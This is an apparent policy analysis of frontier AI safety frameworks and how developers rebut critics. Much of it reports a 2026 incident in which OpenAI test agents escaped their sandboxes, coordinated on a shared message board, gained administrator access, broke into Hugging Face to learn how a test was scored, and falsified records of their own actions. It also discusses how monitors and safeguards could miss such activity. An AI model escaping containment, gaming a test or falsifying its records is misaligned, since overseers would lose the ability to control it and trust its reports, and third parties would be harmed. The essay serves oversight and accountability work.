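|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2 | 20% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 35% | 5 points | 25 points |
| 10 | 60% | 5 points | 50 points |

All ten developers report their own contribution accurately, yet novices end up six times as likely to succeed. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. In practice the steps may be even harder to notice, because some tests in the gpt-oss study had margins of error of several points, so a real five-point increase could look like no increase.

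A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 tools, prevents this at the threshold because the tenth developer has to count all 50 points. The European code also limits the drift. A model that skipped parts of the full assessment because it resembled a reference model apparently cannot become the reference for the next one. But the code's security exemption has no such limit, and its baseline rises whenever a more capable model becomes available for anyone to download.

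The tenth developer can reasonably reply that if the ninth model is already free to download, withholding the tenth leaves novices with a 55% chance instead of 60%. That prevents five points of added risk rather than 50, because keeping the tenth model private doesn't remove the other nine.

One company can do little to prevent misuse when comparable models are already public, but this holds only as long as those models stay available. Nobody can recall weights that people have already copied, while a rival may fix its chatbot's filters next week. If a developer had weakened its own protections because the rival's filters were weak, its model would then be the easier one to misuse. Pointing to a downloadable model is therefore a much better defense than pointing to a rival's paid service.

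The reply also leaves out how the ninth model came to be public. If all ten developers had measured from 2021 and required safeguards once the increase reached 10 points, they would have started protecting their models at the second release. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each owner can truthfully say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

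Frameworks usually require filters, monitoring or checks on users, and the developers of most closed models can add these and still sell the model. If other dangerous models are already public, that may be a good reason not to withhold a new one, but it is a much weaker reason to release it without protections that the company promised and can afford.

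## What did the Hugging Face intrusion show about OpenAI's earlier answers?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity, and in February it had defended GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that it lacked long-range autonomy. The intrusion provided evidence about the cybersecurity capabilities and long-range autonomy of OpenAI's models, and no planned test had produced that evidence.

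### Warnings before the release

OpenAI tests dangerous abilities in sandboxes, computing environments that are meant to be closed off from the internet and the rest of its network. It runs many copies of a model at once, each as a separate agent with its own task. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI described how agents had been getting around these limits since the spring:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
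|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file, which began an improvised message board | Reported no response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to the internal service that supplies their software | Released a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | Staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
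| July 5 | Had overloaded the software service the night before | Found the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline |
| July 7–8 | Got back onto the internet | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| July 9 | Gained deeper control of the test machines | Published the GPT-5.6 system card |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not notice |
| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | Received an alert, linked its models to Hugging Face and disclosed the intrusion |

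The preview date comes from NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor. OpenAI limited the preview to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

The break-in at Hugging Face began two days after OpenAI published the system card, so the company could not have considered the break-in when it rated GPT-5.6. But OpenAI staff had known since July 5 that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken over an internal service. Staff had also seen the message board by June 27, though the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board.

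In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI posted the same day, says they "should have". The summary is more accurate, because OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding the compromise, without understanding how the agents had been cooperating.

These warnings are weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the research model. OpenAI attributes an unauthorized administrator account in June to the research model and does not say whether Sol took part in that compromise. But the two models are of similar scale, so what the research model had done inside OpenAI was relevant to what Sol might be able to do. OpenAI did not mention the compromise when it explained GPT-5.6's cybersecurity rating in the system card.

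### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below Critical

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of well-protected critical systems without human help. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) The second is that it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

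OpenAI listed one of its own tests, VulnLMP, at the Critical level. In this test, the model gets the source code of widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, and can pursue many lines of research for days. GPT-5.6 Sol found promising flaws and gained partial control through some of them, but never built a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was judging which leads were worth pursuing.

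Irregular, the security company that had tested earlier OpenAI models, asked Sol to find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest. Some of the flaws it found were serious and in widely used systems. Together with VulnLMP, this is reasonable evidence that Sol did not meet the exploit condition, since it succeeded only occasionally and failed against the best-protected targets.

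OpenAI had less evidence on the strategy condition. VulnLMP does not test whether a model can plan and carry out an attack on an organization. The closest evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks. Sol completed one of them in most attempts. It never finished another, which had antivirus software on every machine, but it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. That falls short of the strategy condition, though not by much. Neither network was as large or complex as a real company's.

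### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents working on the unsolved tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and many found the message board.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but might help the group.

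The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. No person directed any of this. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many agents already had the correct answers but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so they gained nothing from days of work.

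Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on July 20, while investigating an alert about its own network.

### Did either model meet the Critical definition?

Critics soon argued that at least one of the models had reached the Critical threshold. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model was Critical. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. But he also pointed to the framework's phrase "of all severity levels", because the agents may not have found the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

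Johnston's doubt is justified. The intrusion does not establish that the research model met the exploit condition. OpenAI says that in the clearest case of agents taking over a machine through its operating system's kernel, on July 19, they used a flaw that was already public. The zero-days it describes were mainly in the software service and Hugging Face's servers, which are hardly "many" critical systems.

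However, the strategy condition does not include the words "of all severity levels", and a model needs to meet only one condition. The agents chose their own target, planned the attack and carried it out over several days. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and in July it said advanced models could exploit novel attack paths without seeing the source code. These statements cover most of the strategy condition.

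OpenAI could still object that the strategy was not novel. It wrote in the technical report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and human attackers also use exposed passwords and move from one server to the next. It could also say that hundreds of agents together achieved what no single agent could have, which METR thinks is likely true of some of the agents' achievements.

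The objection about numbers is weak, because anyone who can run one copy of a model can run hundreds. OpenAI's policy is to test a model with the best available harness, and adding a shared message board to a harness is simple. The objection about novelty is stronger, since the framework does not define "novel". But the agents combined several unknown flaws in two companies' systems and decided among themselves how to divide the work, which is more than the routine use of old methods. The research model probably met the strategy condition, though a careful assessor could disagree.

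One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server by reproducing an exploit that was already in use. It then tried to get broader access and failed. Other Sol agents copied or read small amounts of private data. These actions show that Sol could take part in a serious attack, but not that it could have devised this one.

### OpenAI's answer about the rating

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the incident at a press event on July 23, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, a spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. On July 28, OpenAI said it would also review the matter under its Preparedness Framework after the investigation.

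OpenAI gave a partial answer on August 6, when it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. In *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), the company rated the new version below Critical because its measured capabilities were similar to those of the July version. It did not mention the intrusion when it explained the rating. It listed VulnLMP among its cybersecurity tests but gave results only for capture-the-flag, CVE-Bench and the cyber range, which are all easier. Even if the comparison shows that the update changed little, the July rating could still have been wrong.

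OpenAI repeated the next day that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. This answered the question about Sol, but OpenAI did not explain how the intrusion had affected its view.

OpenAI has been less clear about the research model. The technical report does not give it a rating. On September 1, OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which implies that it had never designated the research model as Critical. The company may have assessed the research model and found it below Critical, or it may never have completed an assessment. OpenAI has not published a direct answer to Calvin's question, which was about this model.

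OpenAI has also stressed that it never intended to release the research model, though its first disclosure called the model "pre-release". OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it, because such a model can do damage before any customer uses it.

### Which model did most of the work?

OpenAI says the research model was the main driver of the intrusion. METR supports this, estimating that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol. If those shares also hold for the 700 agents that joined the attack, roughly 35 of them ran on Sol.

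METR had limited time and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. That is a bigger concern for its account of the agents' motives than for a count of how many agents ran on each model.

The 95% figure still does not show that Sol was less likely to attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and neither report gives the number that ran on each model. If OpenAI launched 19 agents on the research model for every one on Sol, agents on both models joined in at the same rate.

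A later experiment gives a better idea of Sol's behavior. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, which were off limits. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests.

This result is evidence that the intrusion was not limited to one unusual research model, because the model customers were using had a strong tendency to act similarly under similar conditions. But OpenAI chose very hard or impossible tasks and told Sol to develop exploits, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. It also measures how often Sol tried to reach the targets, not its ability to break into them.

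### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI had switched off some of the protections that apply to customers' requests, as it usually does in capability tests. The intrusion therefore doesn't show whether the version of GPT-5.6 available to customers could have carried out a similar one.

In August, OpenAI wrote that its production safeguards "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. In September, it went further and said that it believed they "would have prevented" it. The technical report gives three main pieces of evidence:

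- The filters used for customers flagged the answers in ExploitGym as dangerous.
- Attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with its production harness and instructions.
- A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI rechecked.

The evidence about the filters is persuasive for ordinary customers. If the filters had been on, they would probably have stopped the agents from working on the test at all. METR did not investigate the safeguards but thought the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

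The hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when many agents are running. If 1,000 agents each have a 50% chance of trying to compromise a system, the reduction lowers each agent's chance to 0.5%. About five would still try, and if they act independently, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others, so even a few attempts could have mattered. OpenAI would have had to rely on its other safeguards to stop them.

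The check on recorded actions has a different weakness. It shows that the reviewing model would have objected, but not what the agents would have done next, and they had already spent days finding ways around obstacles.

Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all in small experiments. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed had affected the logs that its monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's report of altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Falsified records could mislead a reviewer that looks only at actions. A monitor that also reads the model's reasoning would be harder to fool, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

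OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests, which examined dangerous abilities with other protections off. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI already had much of the technology it needed to catch the agents early.

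OpenAI's claim is plausible for customers using GPT-5.6 normally. It does not answer the criticism that the company lacked adequate safeguards during development, because the production safeguards were not in place then.

### Astra's Critical rating and release

OpenAI was also preparing Astra for release. It could not rule out the Critical level on August 7, but concluded by September 1 that Astra had reached it. Its experts had tested Astra's exploits directly on hardened software, and OpenAI published the rating before the release without prompting from critics.

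OpenAI said Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, and nothing in either investigation contradicts this. But on July 19, during the attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents running on a different model from the Astra family found material left by the earlier attackers and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that agents in the wider attack on OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the related model had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behavior. The distinction is fair when judging how Astra behaves, but the incident was still a reason to take Astra's capabilities seriously.

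Before releasing Astra on September 3, OpenAI added monitors that can stop the model if it takes unauthorized actions, and restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Astra did not try to reach the planted targets in the experiment, but OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

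In another simulation, OpenAI used more than 54,000 tasks from its internal coding work and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. It acknowledged that these results are harder to interpret when a model realizes it is being tested. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behavior may be a warning sign. It also notes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which would weaken the kind of monitoring OpenAI added after the intrusion. The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaved better in tests, but it does not show that the model would behave as well in a situation like the one in July.

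### Did a partial pause count as halting development?

Nolan reported that OpenAI promised in its framework to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

OpenAI had shut down the known copies of the research model by July 23, and two days later it ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. From late July, it therefore kept the promise for that model, whether or not the model was Critical. But if the model was already Critical in June, OpenAI should have stopped much earlier.

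OpenAI only partly paused its work on Astra. After the intrusion, it suspended some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 7, when it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It restarted a large training run for future versions on August 28, four days before it rated Astra Critical.

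OpenAI has two possible defenses. One is that the promise did not apply until it had concluded that Astra was Critical. The other is that the promise requires it to specify the right standards, not to finish building every safeguard. If it had specified those standards by August 7, it could continue any work that met them.

The argument about timing fits poorly with OpenAI's decision in February to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without waiting for proof. If OpenAI had applied the same caution at the Critical level, it would have halted Astra's development on August 7 unless the standards were already in place.

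The argument about standards is better, but OpenAI has not shown that it is true. On August 7, OpenAI listed controls such as isolated test environments and stronger protection against theft, and said it was still putting them in place. It did not say that this list was its Critical standard. Without a dated copy of that standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise during August. The partial pause was a burdensome precaution, but most readers would not call it a halt.

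### February's autonomy defense

After the intrusion, Johnston told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were.

He was right about the research model. Its agents pursued a goal for days without human direction, recovered from setbacks and carried out a serious cyberattack. OpenAI's framework uses such an attack as its example of this autonomy. The agents sometimes interfered with one another's work, but human attackers do that too.

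OpenAI therefore could not use its February defense for the research model, even on its own reading of the rule. It might argue instead that the safeguards are required only for large-scale internal deployment, and that only a few employees used this model. That argument is weak because the company ran the model as a very large number of agents at once. It is also unclear from the framework whether testing counts as deployment.

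The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is mixed. Sol did not do most of the work in the Hugging Face intrusion. But on July 21 OpenAI wrote that models such as Sol could increasingly sustain complex cyber operations over long periods, and that the incident implied they could do so in real-world settings. OpenAI had published Sol's system card less than two weeks earlier, without a separate section on long-range autonomy. If OpenAI believed that Sol still lacked that ability, it needed to explain why.

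The intrusion also showed the risk in OpenAI's February approach, which did not require the safeguards until the company had evidence of autonomy. By July, one of its models had this autonomy, and the clearest evidence came from an attack on another company.

Evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol or the research model could sustain an attack in July does not show that OpenAI's February conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex was false. OpenAI had trained the research model specifically to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.3-Codex was also much weaker than the models that followed it. OpenAI later built a harder capture-the-flag test from 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, and reported that Sol scored 96.7% on it.

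The intrusion also does not settle what the framework required in February, because later events cannot change what its words meant at the time. OpenAI could still test its factual claim by running many copies of GPT-5.3-Codex together on a sealed imitation of a company network, with a shared message board and several days to work. If the copies failed repeatedly, OpenAI would have much better evidence for its claim than it had in February.

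## Who can check a developer's rebuttal?

Only OpenAI can let someone run hundreds of copies of GPT-5.3-Codex without its safeguards on a sealed network. Most tests of a developer's rebuttal depend in the same way on something the company holds:

| Answer | Evidence that would test it | Who can get that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is not what the threshold measures | Full results, pass marks chosen before testing, and any expert trials | The company, which decides how much to put in the system card |
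| The testing was unrepresentative | The model version, harness, number of tries and budget, and a chance to rerun the test | Any customer can rerun it with the safeguards on, but only invited testers can switch them off |
| The safeguards were in place | Dated logs and the internal safeguards report | The company, and any assessor or investigator it has to show them to |
| The wording did not require them | Drafts of the rule and the record of the release decision | The company, and an investigator who can demand documents |
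| Comparable models were already public | The same tests on both models, and details of the rival's safeguards | Anyone can test both from outside, but only the rival knows all its safeguards |

Officials with legal powers can sometimes get further than a customer, and so can assessors whom a company invites in.

### What California made binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, made it a legal obligation for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The developer still chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

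The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders can often only estimate how many operations a developer used, so a critic may not know whether the law covers a particular model.

It may also be unclear which document is binding. The Midas Project based its accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI keeps a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations. The California Legislature defined a framework broadly enough to fit either. A court might first have to decide which document bound the company on the day of release.

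A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI says its February note only clarified its wording. If the Preparedness Framework was the binding document and the note changed its requirements, OpenAI had to publish a revised version and a justification by early March. It did not have to do so if the note only explained what the framework already required.

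SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. This ban can cover rebuttals, such as the OpenAI spokesperson's statement to Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply has no such exception. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed that its wording exempted GPT-5.3-Codex, that could excuse its public statements but not any missing safeguards.

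The California Legislature also limited the argument that comparable models are already available. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public can already get in similar form from a source such as a textbook. A rival's chatbot does not qualify as a source because the Legislature excluded foundation models, the broad type of AI model behind chatbots.

The attorney general enforces the penalties, so an accusation from a watchdog leads to a fine only if that office pursues it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law treats as large. Nolan reported that the total could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

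In February 2026, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, even to confirm or deny them. This policy makes sense because if an office denied every investigation it was not conducting, people could infer from its silence which ones it was conducting. The refusal to comment on GPT-5.3-Codex is therefore not evidence for either side.

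### What the public and the state can see

By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Because the law requires only summaries, the developer can probably comply without publishing its pass marks, its harness or the number of tries it allowed.

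The company may also redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could still ask for the full document after the developer retired the model.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's misalignment safeguards concerned use inside OpenAI, where the public sees much less. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A state official might therefore read a summary of OpenAI's assessment of a model's autonomy that The Midas Project could not.

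Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face intrusion could fit only the remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents falsified records, but OpenAI could argue that the incident did not meet the other conditions.

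From 2027, the state will publish yearly reports on these incidents, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the information will be anonymized and aggregated. Critics will therefore have trouble linking a reported incident to a particular model.

Employees are another possible source. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. Under this protection, an employee who had seen early drafts of OpenAI's rule on autonomy could tell those authorities what its authors meant. The protection does not cover leaks to journalists, and according to the California Assembly analysis, the amendments left out contractors, among others.

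Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. The main limit for someone testing a rebuttal is that the law makes a company's account of its evidence public but leaves most of the evidence private.

### Other authorities

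New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As a bill, it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which compared it with California's bill before either became law. Faster reports could help officials secure logs while they are fresh. Illinois will give outsiders more access. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

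In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice report their risk assessments to the AI Office, with some exemptions for models similar to one already assessed. Under the AI Act (2024), the European Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It could use these powers to rerun a disputed test under better conditions, but the public would learn the result only if the Commission released it.

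On August 3, 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion and asked it to preserve eleven kinds of material (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). These included everything about the unreleased research model, any internal review of the intrusion, and any recommendations for more safeguards during testing. The letter cited consumer protection and data privacy laws. It did not mention OpenAI's framework or ask the company to hand anything over, but the preserved records could later show whether staff had ever compared the research model with the Critical threshold.

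They also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced exploitation, at least until it could show that it could run them safely. The request is understandable after a test led to a real break-in. But OpenAI uses such tests to check whether a model has reached the Critical threshold, so a long halt would leave the company and its critics with less evidence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for records on safety incidents and safeguards. Because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, it could check a company's claim that safeguards were running against the company's own logs. It could do this without interpreting the company's safety framework.

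### METR at Anthropic

Assessors invited by a company can see evidence without a subpoena, on terms the company accepts. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of that material would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto publication.

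METR had already tested Anthropic's arguments in May, with less access, when it reviewed the claims about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and the company answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a survey of how staff used the models was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's review showed that an assessor could publicly reject the company's reasoning, although it did not show that Anthropic's conclusion was false.

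Access to unpublished material mattered again with the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one could easily think that Anthropic's estimate was further below two, and more certain, than it was.

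Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR then spent eleven weeks making its own estimate, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. A threshold set at a doubling falls in the middle of that range, so even with greater access, METR's estimate does not clearly show whether the threshold was crossed.

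Readers also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

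METR has some reason to stay on good terms with a company whose data it wants to see again, but it publicly disagreed with Anthropic in both May and November.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four groups that will examine its work from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which give each group a different task:

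| Assessor | What it will examine | How the work is set up |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR chooses its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
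| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and correct training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The assessors could produce useful evidence about misalignment safeguards, which were at issue for GPT-5.3-Codex. But their tasks don't include deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity, so critics will still depend on system cards for that.

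Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had not been running on release day, for example, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. The paper calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

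Transluce faces a stricter rule for some models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. Under the same terms, an assessor in July could not have published its findings on the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce will send its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee can check claims that outsiders can't. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

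Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show how staff understood a disputed rule before the release, so lacking them is a serious gap for anyone checking a rebuttal about the rule's wording. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

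By December, Apollo was also complaining about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. If Meinke is right, Apollo can't properly assess one of the claims in its original plan, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because part of one training run provides little evidence about that. Apollo can publish its limits, so it could at least object if OpenAI presented an incomplete assessment as a clean result.

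### Does the law reward vague promises?

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Two developers might have identical safeguards but make different promises. If one promises ten specific controls, each with an independent 5% chance of lapsing at some point in a year, it has about a 40% chance of at least one violation that year (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the other promises "appropriate safeguards", nobody can easily prove that it broke its promise. The first developer gives the public much more to check but takes on more legal risk by doing so.

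Developers who disclose problems run a similar risk. OpenAI's admissions in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card about its wording, autonomy tests and monitoring made it much easier to argue the case against the company. A company that left them out would have been harder to accuse, and an omission is not obviously a false statement. A developer might even avoid tests that could produce bad news. According to PulseAugur, METR acknowledged in a note that disclosure rules could discourage companies from discovering risks.

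It is harder to show that this has happened. Anthropic made its policy less specific in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition from less careful developers as the reason. OpenAI dropped its separate section on long-range autonomy by July, but no public evidence connects that decision to the law. The maximum penalty of $1 million may also be too small to discourage such large companies from making detailed promises, but in that case it is also too small to make them keep those promises.

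The good-faith exception gives candid companies some protection, since a developer that publishes its doubts has evidence that it was not trying to mislead anyone. Regulators could extend this protection by reducing penalties for breaches that companies report themselves. Under tiered disclosure, which METR also proposed, companies would share sensitive details with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This makes honesty less risky for companies, but critics then have to trust whoever receives the information.

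Minimum standards would address the problem more directly. If every developer had to test for long-range autonomy before using a model widely in-house, a company would gain nothing by leaving the subject out of its framework. But it is hard to decide what counts as a pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. She therefore wants more of the evidence made public so that standards can develop. Even before people agree on how much danger is acceptable, lawmakers could require developers to set their pass marks before testing, report the model version and number of tries, and record the date each safeguard began running.

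According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, giving the new auditing industry time to grow. The law firm Steptoe notes that the final law left them out. An auditor with access to logs and internal documents could have checked whether a safeguard was running and what staff believed a rule meant.

The proposed audits would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols, so a company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could easily pass. Auditors would also need a minimum standard, or at least the power to report publicly that a promise was too vague to check.
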